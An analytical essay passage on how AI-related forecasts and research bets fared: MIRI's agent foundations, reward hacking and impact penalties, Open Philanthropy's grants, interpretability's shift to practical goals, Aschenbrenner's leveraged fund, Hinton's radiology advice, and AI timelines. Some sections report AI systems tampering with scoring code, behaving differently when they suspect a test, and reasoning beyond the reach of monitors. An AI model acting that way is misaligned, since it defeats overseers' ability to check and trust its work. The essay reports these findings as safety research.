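The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, was writing about the dangers of advanced AI by 2001 and turned to full-time technical research in 2013. Its main programme was called *agent foundations*. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes the goal as an agent architecture that will "reliably and autonomously pursue a set of objectives", even in situations its programmers never imagined. MIRI's researchers thought that developers who didn't understand how an agent ought to reason would make early design mistakes that would be very hard to correct later. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, compared these mistakes to an early 1970s decision about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, a decision that still causes security flaws.

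The researchers asked how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, how it should choose when others can predict its choice, and how it could trust a successor smarter than itself. Their best-known result, logical induction (2016), concerns mathematical statements that an agent hasn't had time to check. Standard probability theory assumes that reasoners already know every logical consequence of their beliefs, so they must give the statement "the millionth digit of π is 7" a probability of either 0 or 1. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would more sensibly say 10%.

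Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues at MIRI treated a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. The prices are good if no trader with a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. For example, if the reasoner kept pricing statements about uncalculated digits at 30 cents, a trader could make unlimited profits by repeatedly selling those shares. Garrabrant's group proved that an algorithm can set prices no such trader can exploit. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but it shows that a reasoner can have sensible beliefs about unproved mathematics.

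Training gives a language model whatever habits helped it predict text and earn rewards, so nobody chooses its decision theory or its rule for handling unproved statements. One early contributor to agent foundations, whose work underlies a well-known result on cooperation between computer programs, still loves the field but doesn't think it has much to do with the AI that companies are developing now.

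MIRI's less mathematical ideas lasted better. One was corrigibility, meaning that an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off. Long before language models, MIRI's circle also discussed the possibility that a system might end up with different goals from the ones its developers trained it for. Safety teams now test language models for both.

How much the mismatch matters depends on how the theory was supposed to help. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separated four arguments for this kind of research, and each needs something different to be true:

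| How the theory would help | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| **Precise specification**: developers build an agent to the theory's design | Developers design an agent's reasoning by hand |
| **Prediction**: the theory forecasts how an agent will behave | Real agents reason roughly like the ideal ones |
| **Deconfusion**: researchers think more clearly about agents | Clearer concepts help whatever the agent is made of |
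| **Incidental utility**: the work turns up something useful along the way | Some of the results find a use |

Precise specification isn't possible for now with language models, and prediction is doubtful. Deconfusion could still work, and the spread of ideas such as corrigibility is some evidence that it has. But researchers in almost any programme can claim to have made people think more clearly, so a funder would struggle to tell when they hadn't.

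### Agents that learn only from reward

Other researchers worked on problems closer to the AI of their day. Around 2016, the most impressive agents were game-playing systems that had learned largely through reinforcement learning, by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, describes how such an agent could go wrong, using a cleaning robot as its main example.

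The robot might cause a harmful side effect, such as knocking over a vase because going around it takes longer. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera. This is *reward hacking*, or getting a high score without doing what the designer wanted. The robot might also try a wet mop on an electrical socket, or bring habits from an office into a factory where they are dangerous. The fifth problem was *scalable oversight*, which means supervising an agent properly when people have time to check only a little of its work.

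In 2017 a team at DeepMind turned problems like these into *AI Safety Gridworlds*, eight small games played on a grid. In one, the agent waters tomatoes and earns points for every tomato that looks watered. If it steps on one particular square, a bucket covers its head and all the tomatoes look watered. Each game also has a hidden score for what the designer wanted. Two standard learning algorithms did badly on these games.

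*Impact measures* were a proposed solution to the vase problem. The designer subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the agent changes too much about the world. In one version, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, the adjusted reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* is

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × average of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

*R* is the ordinary reward and ∅ means doing nothing. Each *Q*ᵢ measures how well the agent could achieve some other goal *i* afterwards, and the average is taken over many of these goals. The penalty is large if an action greatly changes what the agent could do next, for better or worse. The designer sets λ to decide how much the penalty counts.

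Suppose the robot earns 10 for walking straight through the vase and 9 for going around it, and that the first route changes its other options by an average of 4 and the second by 0.5. If λ is 1, the adjusted rewards are 6 and 8.5, so the robot goes around. If λ is 0.1, they are 9.6 and 8.95, so the robot walks through the vase and breaks it. If λ is 20, both are negative, and the robot does best by never moving. Even a well-chosen λ can produce odd behaviour under some versions of the penalty. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind described an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back on the belt because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

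This research assumed that an agent starts with no information about people and learns to avoid breaking vases only if the reward or the penalty discourages it. A language model has been trained on many descriptions of broken vases and annoyed owners. It can usually explain why it shouldn't break one, so the harder problem is getting it to act accordingly. Turner's group got a version of the penalty to work in a larger video game, but an agent on the internet has far more options than a game character. Developers mostly rely on restricted access, training and monitoring instead.

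The problems that the penalties were meant to solve still arose, though the penalties themselves did not transfer. In 2025 METR found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes tampered with the timer or the scoring code when asked to make a program faster, which is a version of the bucket trick. Harmful side effects have also appeared. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists computer attacks on real people and systems among the unwanted actions of Claude and other models. A method for training reinforcement learners on people's judgements did transfer, and became RLHF, which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT.

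The 2016 list of problems still applies to almost any capable agent, but most of the solutions have not spread beyond the agents they were designed for. Funding a penalty that worked in gridworlds was therefore a narrower bet than funding the list, though the money probably also supported a researcher who went on to work on language models.

### How Open Philanthropy sized its bets

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was one of the first large funders of both kinds of research. Its grants are useful evidence because it published its reasons for them at the time.

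| Recipient | Year | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, for a call for research proposals | 2015 | $1.19 million | about $0.4 million over three years |
| MIRI | 2016 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, University of California, Berkeley | 2016 | $5.56 million | $1.1 million |
| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (Mila) | 2017 | $2.4 million | $0.6 million |
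| MIRI | 2017 | $3.75 million | $1.25 million |

In 2017 it also gave $30 million to OpenAI, much more than to all of these together.

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI after an unusually thorough review. MIRI chose five of its recent results, and Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers and eight outside academics examine them. The reviewers thought most of the work was difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress.

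The advisers also strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came within 20 years through deep learning (training large neural networks). Open Philanthropy turned down an option of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000 for one year, which was still the largest grant MIRI had ever received (MIRI, 2016). Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving anything included its uncertainty about its own assessment, the value of having researchers who thought differently, and MIRI's early work on what advanced AI should value.

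Daniel Dewey, who led the funder's work on technical AI safety, published his own estimates in 2017. He gave the theory about a 25% chance of applying to advanced AI systems. Because few AI researchers supported it, he put the chance that a mature version would significantly help them at about 20%, then halved this because other safety research might make the theory unnecessary. The resulting 10% is close to an estimate of fit, though it is conditional on MIRI finishing the theory. Dewey thought it more promising to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, which is much closer to what developers later did with language models.

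#### Did the money follow prestige?

Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind researcher who now works on agent foundations, thinks Open Philanthropy's reasoning was much worse than this suggests. By his account, Karnofsky heard MIRI's arguments about AI risk in 2007 but discounted them for years, largely because MIRI lacked impressive endorsements. Karnofsky changed his mind after well-known people praised Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which made similar arguments. Ngo thinks Karnofsky then repeated the mistake by sending most of the money to prestigious institutions, even though MIRI's foresight was strong evidence that it understood the problem. Ngo points out that the Berkeley centre received about ten times as much as MIRI in 2016, and that MIRI got less than 10% of the funder's AI safety money in 2017.

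The totals exaggerate the difference. Berkeley's grant covered five years and MIRI's covered one, so the yearly gap was about two to one. In 2017 MIRI received twice as much a year as Mila and slightly more than Berkeley. MIRI's share that year was small mostly because of the OpenAI grant, and without that grant it would have been roughly a quarter.

Reputation did matter to the funder, though, as its grant pages show. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016* praises the centre's leader, Stuart Russell, for his standing in the field as well as his concern about AI risk. It also records a forecast for judging the grant later, which gave a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's advisers. A centre could meet both conditions without making any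 AI system safer.

The grant's stated purpose was to build a field. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that many of the most talented machine learning researchers passed through Yoshua Bengio's group at Mila. Its advisers had reservations about parts of his research plan, but Open Philanthropy would have considered the grant worthwhile even if he had followed that plan exactly. A laboratory's fame helps it attract students, but is much weaker evidence that its ideas about AI risk are correct. Ngo's criticism is strongest where the funder treated fame as evidence that those ideas were correct.

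MIRI's larger grant is an example. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* attributes the increase largely to one very positive review of logical induction, and stresses that the machine learning community considered the reviewer outstanding. The funder's advisers remained sceptical on balance. All four advisers on the 2016 review had also recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so they were judging an alternative to their own agenda. That doesn't make them wrong, and one of them, Paul Christiano, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

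Grants to established academics carried a different risk, that the money would not change what research got done. The Future of Life Institute funded 37 projects through its call for proposals, about eight of which probably would not have been funded without Open Philanthropy's money. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy judged that six of those eight had gone fairly well. But it had become more worried that some researchers were describing work they would have done anyway as AI safety. Funding a proposal like that can have almost no counterfactual impact, even when the proposal looks like a good match for the AI that is coming.

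The advisers were right about what advanced AI would be made of, and Open Philanthropy did roughly what a careful funder should do with research that probably won't fit the AI that gets built. It kept its funding small, explained why, and paid for some continued work in case it was wrong. In 2019 it added another $2.65 million over two years.

Ngo accepts that the forecast of *prosaic AI*, meaning advanced AI built by scaling known methods without new insight into the nature of intelligence, has largely come true. But prosaic AI was also a research strategy, and he argues that the accuracy of the forecast doesn't show that safety researchers should have given up looking for a deeper theory. If people can build powerful agents without understanding them, they may need a theory of agents more, even though it becomes harder to apply.

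### Explaining a network completely

Mechanistic interpretability fit the AI that arrived better, because it studies neural networks and language models are neural networks. Its most ambitious aim was to explain a network completely. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe this as the hope of reading a network "the way we read a computer program". With such an explanation, a safety team could look for dangerous goals directly instead of guessing at them from behaviour. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that researchers might achieve such understanding before models became overwhelmingly powerful.

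This aim depended on a further assumption, that people can separate a network into parts they understand. The obvious parts are its neurons, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts, or features, than it has neurons. It gives each feature *j* a direction *w*ⱼ in the space of its internal activity and adds up the active ones:

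*h* = *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + *x*₃*w*₃ + …

Here *h* is the activity and *x*ⱼ is how strongly feature *j* is present. If every direction has length 1, a later part of the network can read feature *i* by taking the dot product of *h* with *w*ᵢ, which gives

*x*ᵢ + the sum over all other features *j* of *x*ⱼ(*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)

The sum is interference. It would be zero if all the directions were at right angles, but there are too many features for that. With three features and two neurons, for example, the directions can be at most 120 degrees apart, which makes each dot product −0.5. When the first feature has strength 1 and the others are absent, the other two have readings of −0.5 instead of 0. A network can still work if few features are active at once and it discards negative readings, but the interference makes the network hard for people to understand.

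Researchers made progress with *dictionary learning*, which trains a second network to rewrite a model's internal activity as a much larger set of features, with only a few active at a time. In 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

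Even a perfect list of a model's features wouldn't fully explain the model, because it leaves out how the features affect each other. Turner and colleagues explain that superposition also affects the connections between features. Two features that never interact in practice can appear strongly connected, and a reader may think the connection has an effect. To study these false connections, the researchers trained a single-layer model, the first trained language model in which they could point to specific examples. Leading models have many layers and are vastly larger, so in August 2026 a complete explanation of one was still a very long way off.

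#### Two teams change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team was the first to give up complete explanation as its main goal. Early in 2025 it tested whether features from dictionary learning helped to recognise harmful requests. A *linear probe*, which simply fits a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers to labelled examples, did better. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, said in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, because he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. He still considered the field's tools useful.

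That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well. The team would measure progress with *proxy tasks*, tests on today's models that stand in for those problems.

Nanda explained the change with an example in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for bad behaviour, the model sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested, which made its good behaviour less reassuring. Researchers found patterns of internal activity linked to this suspicion, suppressed them and ran the tests again, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. The researchers had learned something important about the model's safety with a fairly simple tool, without explaining most of the network.

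A year later, Anthropic's team announced a similar change. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly pursued a complete understanding of neural networks, but now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that staff need to find out why models misbehaved in real incidents, and can't wait for a full theory.

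In an early 2026 essay about why he had become more pessimistic, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan wrote that ambitious technical research had largely not paid off. His examples included interpretability, the Alignment Research Center's attempts to find out what a model knows but doesn't report, singular learning theory (which uses geometry to study how networks learn), and the idea of building AI scientists that don't act as agents. Work on all of these continues, but in his view none has produced a massive success. He was comparing them with what he had hoped for in 2024, though, and two years is a short time for basic research.

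The best practical evidence against this verdict comes from interpretability. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, and Lindsey reports that Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools for its models in production. The team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. A translation can also be fluent but wrong, which a complete explanation was supposed to rule out. The field has therefore produced something useful, but much weaker than what its most ambitious researchers wanted.

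#### The risk in proxy tasks

Some people think the two teams have given up too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* acknowledges the appeal of frequent feedback to people who expect powerful AI soon, but objects to judging interpretability tools by a chosen downstream measure. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that the most important breakthroughs rarely have a theory of change in advance. Newton, for example, could not have predicted what mechanics would be good for, especially before he invented it.

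Proxy tasks also have basis risk, because a tool can do well on today's models and fail on their successors, much as an impact penalty could work in a gridworld and be of little use for a language model. Testing on today's models does protect a team from spending ten years on a theory that fits no real system, since the team soon learns when a tool doesn't work. Short projects also limit the damage when a tool fails on later models, because the team can change course every year, but they make it unlikely that anyone will find the deeper theory that might have worked on both current and later models.

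### How much the mismatches cost

Ngo defended MIRI's bet partly because its plan began with understanding agents, so if MIRI never developed a theory of them, nobody would have built anything dangerous from it. Another participant in the discussion disagreed, saying that MIRI had once planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team and that more money in 2016 might have paid for an attempt. Ngo doubted that this was still the plan in 2016. Even if it was, he argued, MIRI would have had to work out the theory before building anything, and doing so would have changed the situation completely.

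Little money was at stake, since MIRI's whole budget was about $2 million a year in 2016. The greater loss was probably the time of talented people who could have worked on something else, although Open Philanthropy thought that most of the researchers MIRI attracted would not otherwise have gone anywhere they could do more good. Open Philanthropy was more worried about MIRI's undiplomatic communication, which it believed had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the subject.

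Defenders of all these agendas can also say that exploratory research should mostly fail. Suppose a funder supports ten agendas and each has a 10% chance of a major success. If the outcomes are independent, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But if all ten need AI to arrive through some route other than deep learning, they will tend to fail together, and the probability of at least one success may be little more than 10%. Spreading money over many projects helps only if they depend on different assumptions. Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI, Berkeley and Mila were fairly well diversified in this way, because Mila's expertise in deep learning would be valuable if MIRI's theory turned out to be useless.

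Researchers may also be unable to develop a theory before the machine exists. In the discussion of Ngo's essay, one reader argued that engineers built steam engines more than a century before scientists developed thermodynamics. Another replied that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's earlier discoveries about heat. But Black could boil water and measure it, whereas MIRI's researchers worked before there were any advanced agents to measure, and there are now many.

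Whether MIRI chose badly depends on its leaders' belief that catastrophe was very likely without progress on the theory, a belief that had little to do with AI's trajectory. They also knew of no other approach that could replace the theory. If they were right, even a 10% chance that a finished theory would help was worth pursuing. A donor who thought human feedback would probably be enough had much less reason to fund the work. From September 2016, that donor could also read on a public page that Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted the theory would help if transformative AI came soon through deep learning, though the page left out their detailed reasoning.

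The reinforcement learning researchers had a better excuse at first, since the leading agents of 2016 and 2017 did learn from reward in games. That excuse weakened in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that a model trained only to predict text could do many tasks that nobody had trained it for. Anyone who started a gridworld project after that needed a reason to expect the results to carry over to language models.

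## Right about the direction, wrong about the date or the path

The researchers who built gridworlds expected powerful agents and got agents of a different kind. A forecaster can also be right about the kind of AI that is coming but not know when it will arrive or what will happen along the way. The forecast "AI will read medical scans better than doctors" would be correct whether it came true in 2020 or 2060. A medical school needs to know whether it will happen during its students' careers, and whether hospitals will then employ fewer doctors or just order more scans.

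Many decisions depend on a date even if nobody writes one down. An investor who borrows has to satisfy the lender until the bet pays off. A young doctor needs decades of work to justify the years of training, and a vaccine programme may take 15 years to protect anyone.

### The Situational Awareness fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of AI infrastructure spending was too low, but his hedge fund still nearly collapsed. He published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024 and launched a fund of the same name. In a Fortune profile, Goldman (2025) traces the essay's core argument to the steady improvement of models trained with more data and computing power. Aschenbrenner expected AI to match and then surpass human intelligence much sooner than most investors did. He told an interviewer that someone might make a hundred times their money if investors recognised this overnight.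 The fund was therefore betting both on AI and on when other investors would change their minds.

Aschenbrenner's fund mostly bought shares in companies that supply what AI developers need. Goldman (2026), in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*, reported that filings from February showed about $5.5 billion in American shares. The largest holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells. Others included CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and Bitcoin miners, whose sites already had the electricity that data centres need. According to The Free Press, the fund also bet against software companies such as Salesforce and Intuit because Aschenbrenner expected AI models to destroy much of their business. It *shorted* their shares, meaning it borrowed and sold them in the hope of buying them back for less.

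This worked very well for a long time. The fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025. It gained 439% in the first half of 2026, according to The Decoder, which cites the Financial Times. By then the fund had grown to $45 billion and was borrowing three to four dollars for every dollar of its own capital, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*.

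In July 2026 traders began to worry that companies were spending heavily on AI infrastructure without clear returns. Some memory-chip shares fell by 30%. Rival traders worked out what Aschenbrenner's fund owned and shorted those holdings, expecting that he would have to sell. His banks demanded more collateral, and selling shares to raise it pushed prices down further. On 30 July Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, bought most of his publicly traded shares at more than 10% below the market price. *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*, a Bloomberg report (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026), also describes the demands for collateral and the sale to Citadel.

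Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had lost 67% in July but was still up 80% for the year. Those figures agree with the earlier one, since $100 in the fund on 1 January had grown to $539 by the end of June and fell to about $178 after the July loss. Lutz (2026), in *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI*, puts the July loss at an estimated $30 billion. People who invested in 2024 were still well ahead, but anyone who joined at the end of June lost about two-thirds of their money in a month.

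#### How a loan can end a bet early

Suppose investors put $100 into a fund, which borrows another $300 and buys $400 of shares. The lender requires the fund's own capital to be at least 20% of the value of the shares. If the shares fall by 6.25% to $375, the fund still owes $300, so its capital is $75, which is exactly 20%. If they fall any further, the lender can make a *margin call*, a demand for more collateral.

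If the shares fall by 10% instead, the fund has $360 of shares and $60 of capital. Without spare cash, it must sell $60 of shares to get back to 20%, even if its manager is certain they will recover next month. A fall of 25% wipes out its capital. An investor who had bought the same shares without borrowing would have lost a quarter of their money, but could have kept the shares for as long as they liked.

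AI World's *The big AI short that broke Situational Awareness* (2026) used two index funds to approximate the two sides of Aschenbrenner's bet, which was for semiconductor shares and against software shares. Between 23 and 31 July, semiconductor shares fell by nearly 7% and software shares rose by 10%, so both sides lost money. Those moves were not historically unusual, but they were large for a fund with positions worth about four times its capital. The fund needed Aschenbrenner's thesis to hold continuously and could not wait for it to be proved right.

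In lecture slides on investors who bet that a wrong price will correct itself, Franzoni (2026) distinguishes *fundamental risk*, that the correction never comes, from *horizon risk*, that it takes longer than expected, and *margin risk*, that a lender forces the investor to sell before it comes. The slides summarise a 2002 study of 82 cases in which the market valued a company at less than the shares it owned in another company. Although these looked like obvious mistakes, the price never corrected in about 30% of cases. The average wait was 236 days, and waits ranged from 1 day to 2,796. Forecasts of AI are much harder to check than the value of a company's shareholdings, so an investor in AI has even less reason to count on a quick correction.

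Margin risk is worst when the bet looks most attractive. If an asset is underpriced and its price falls further, an investor should want to buy more, but the losses have used up the capital needed to do it. Shleifer and Vishny, in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, point out that most such bets are made by a few specialists who invest other people's money, and argue that these specialists can become ineffective when prices are furthest from their true values. Their later survey, *Fire Sales in Finance and Macroeconomics* (2010), explains that forced sellers get poor prices because the buyers who would value the assets most are often short of money at the same time. At four times leverage, selling everything at a 10% discount costs 40% of the fund's capital, before counting the fall in price that forced the sale.

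#### Was the thesis wrong, or only the size of the bet?

The Free Press criticises Aschenbrenner for "going full Kelly", after a formula for the bet size that makes capital grow fastest over the long run. For a fund whose positions are worth *L* times its capital, the yearly growth rate is roughly

*L*μ − *L*²σ²/2

where μ is how far the shares' expected return exceeds the cost of borrowing, and σ is their volatility. The growth rate is highest when *L* = μ/σ². Suppose that AI shares should beat the cost of borrowing by 20% a year and have a volatility of 40%. The best *L* is then 1.25. At an *L* of 4 the growth rate is 0.8 − 1.28 = −0.48, which means that the fund would typically lose about 38% of its capital each year, even though its opinion of the shares was correct.

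At that volatility, Kelly's formula gives an *L* of 4 only for someone who expects to beat the cost of borrowing by 64% a year. Aschenbrenner may have expected this, given his recent returns. He may also have thought that the short positions would reduce the volatility, but they did not in late July.

Parts of the thesis may be wrong as well. AI World calculates that software shares fell by only about 4% between January 2025 and the end of July 2026, so shorting them earned very little. It suggests that Aschenbrenner underestimated how hard it is to replace software companies, which also sell customer relationships, legal compliance and their own data. American output is also on course to grow by about 3% in 2026, far below the more than 10% he has predicted, although he may only be early.

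But the July sale doesn't test these beliefs, because the banks would have demanded collateral whether the fall in prices was a panic or a sensible correction. He also had the better option of holding the same shares with less debt, and the danger was well known. The fund is therefore a fairly clear case of a bad choice based on a belief that has so far been right about AI spending.

Luck also affected the result. During the crisis Aschenbrenner tried to sell $3.5 billion of his stake in Anthropic, but the deal fell through, and Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. In a letter to investors that month, he forecast superintelligence in 2028 (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*). The fund had stopped borrowing and was looking for a chief risk officer. "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally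 wrong, never," he wrote. But he is discussing a return to borrowing, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

### Geoffrey Hinton and the radiologists

At a 2016 conference in Toronto, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that within five years AI would do better than these doctors, who interpret medical images. He allowed that it might take ten years, which have now passed.

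AI has become good at many of the tasks he had in mind. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women, Kristina Lång and her colleagues compared the usual two readings by radiologists with a system in which AI first scored each scan for risk. Most scans then went to one radiologist, and the riskiest went to two. Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists. By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI tools for radiology.

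Yet demand for radiologists has grown. Deena Mousa's 2025 article *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reported that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year. Average pay was about $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists in 2025 than when Hinton gave his advice.

Hinton's advice assumed that a machine that reads scans well can do a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also talked to other doctors, supervised scans, performed procedures and taught. If AI took over every reading and nothing else changed, a hospital could do the same work with 64% of its radiologists. But if faster readings led doctors to order 56% more scans, and the other work grew in proportion, the hospital would need all its radiologists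 again.

Something similar had happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images. Radiologists could read scans much faster, and doctors ordered many more of them.

AI has not taken over every reading, either. Most tools detect only one or a few conditions, while a radiologist examining a chest scan for pneumonia is also expected to notice a tumour. Some tools are much less accurate on images from hospitals whose scanners and patients differ from those in the training data. And when a tool misses a cancer, someone has to be legally responsible. Even in the Swedish trial, at least one radiologist read every scan.

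In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is a reasonable defence of the forecast but a weaker one of the advice, because a student deciding whether to train needs to know about jobs. Someone who started in 2017 would have qualified in about 2022 and entered an excellent job market. Even if AI replaces most radiologists in the 2030s, that doctor may have had ten or more well-paid years.

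Hospitals largely ignored Hinton, but some students seem to have shared his view. In a survey of Canadian medical students published in 2019, about a sixth of those who would otherwise have ranked radiology first said anxiety about AI had put them off. The study of how radiologists spend their time came out before Hinton spoke, so he and the students could have known that reading scans was only part of the job. They could less easily have predicted how many more scans doctors would order.

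### Open Philanthropy's estimate of when

Open Philanthropy had a more detailed forecast. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, who later predicted AI's progress in 2025 well, wrote a long draft report for the funder on when transformative AI would become affordable. Her method uses *biological anchors*, estimates of how much computation nature needed to produce human intelligence.

If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in the billion seconds, or 32 years, that it takes to become a skilled adult. Cotra used that total as a low estimate of the computation training would require. Her high estimate was about 10⁴¹ operations, the computation in all the nervous systems that evolved on the way to humans. She placed estimates for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain between these two, and weighted each estimate by how plausible she found it. She then forecast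 how quickly algorithms would improve, chips would get cheaper and developers' budgets would grow. Her median date for when a developer could afford enough computation was around 2050.

The anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the weights matter a great deal. So do the growth rates. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Epoch AI's later estimate for language models was about eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years cuts the computation needed by a factor of 16, while halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 33,000. The two rates don't measure quite the same thing, but the difference is large enough to move the forecast by many years.

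Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that AI and brains use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody should have predicted human-level AI for the year a computer first ran on 20 watts. He also noted an old joke that forecasters always expect AI in about thirty years, as Cotra's median implied. In 2025 he renewed his criticism of Open Philanthropy's timelines.

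Holden Karnofsky answered the 2021 essay by defending the anchors as a way to set rough bounds. He thought they made it hard to argue that transformative AI was very unlikely this century, even if they could not identify the decade. As evidence came in, Cotra moved her median estimate to about 2040 in 2022, partly because she had come to think AI that could automate AI research would be enough to transform the world.

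In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy's defenders can also point out that it made AI risk a priority on that basis, without waiting for a median date to get closer. A funder can sensibly insure against something it doesn't expect for decades.

But forecasting too late a date can still distort the choice between projects. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 15% chance that transformative AI arrives before 2036, and the right figure is 60%. Projects that help only if it arrives in 2036 or later would look about twice as valuable as they are, because the funder multiplies their benefit by 0.85 instead of 0.4. Projects that help only if it arrives before 2036 would look a quarter as valuable as they are. The funder would neglect urgent work more than it would overspend on slow work. To show that this happened at Open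 Philanthropy, a critic would have to name urgent projects that it turned down because of its timelines.

This dispute is mostly about a belief that is, or may be, wrong. Cotra and Yudkowsky agreed that AI would become powerful enough to transform the world but disagreed about how anyone could know when. Transformative AI has not yet arrived, so a date of 2050 isn't strictly refuted, though the rate of algorithmic progress Cotra assumed now looks much too low. This would be a case of a correct belief used badly if Open Philanthropy had believed there was a substantial chance of early arrival and then planned as though 2050 were certain. Its 2016 statement is evidence against that.

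### Programmes that pay off after many years

Short timelines would also affect funders who have nothing to do with AI. Researchers began work in 1987 on RTS,S, which in 2021 became the first malaria vaccine that the World Health Organization recommended for wide use. In May 2025 the Gates Foundation, one of the largest funders of global health, announced it would spend about $200 billion over the next twenty years and then close. People who expect transformative AI within a few years complain that funders make such plans as if the 2040s will be much like today. By then AI might have cured the diseases in question or caused a catastrophe, and in either case much of the money would have bought nothing.

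The size of this effect depends on when a programme pays off. Suppose that each year there is a fixed chance that AI makes the rest of a programme's benefit worthless. If the benefit would otherwise be the same in every year listed, the share that survives on average is:

| Programme | Years when it pays off | 2% chance a year | 10% chance a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 1 to 3 | 96% | 81% |
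| Scholarships for researchers | 6 to 40 | 64% | 15% |
| A new vaccine | 15 to 40 | 58% | 7% |

At 2% a year, the vaccine programme is the better choice if its full benefit would be at least 1.7 times that of nets for the same money. At 10%, its full benefit would have to be about 11 times that of nets. A funder who has never thought about AI is in effect using 0%, and could be badly wrong about which programme to support.

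Acting on a date that turns out to be too early also wastes value. Suppose the full benefit of the vaccine is four times that of the nets. If the true chance is 10% a year, choosing the vaccine loses about half the value of a full programme of nets. If it is 2%, choosing the nets loses nearly one and a half times that value. With these numbers, the funder should switch to nets only if it is more than about 72% sure that the true chance is 10%.

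If American hospitals had taken Hinton's advice and admitted no new radiology trainees from 2017, they would have lost at least five classes of about 1,000 radiologists by now. That is more than an eighth of the roughly 37,500 radiologists the country had in 2023, and the loss would have come during a shortage. Restarting would not have helped quickly, because a new radiologist needs about five years of training after medical school. A vaccine team that breaks up may take just as long to rebuild.

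The table also assumes that AI can only reduce a programme's value. AI might shorten the wait by helping researchers design a vaccine in months, although they would still have to follow vaccinated children long enough to see whether it protects them. An education can keep some of its value even if the jobs it leads to disappear. Aschenbrenner expects teams of AI agents to do most white-collar work soon, and tells his two younger sisters to study the classics.

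## Plans that depend on someone else acting

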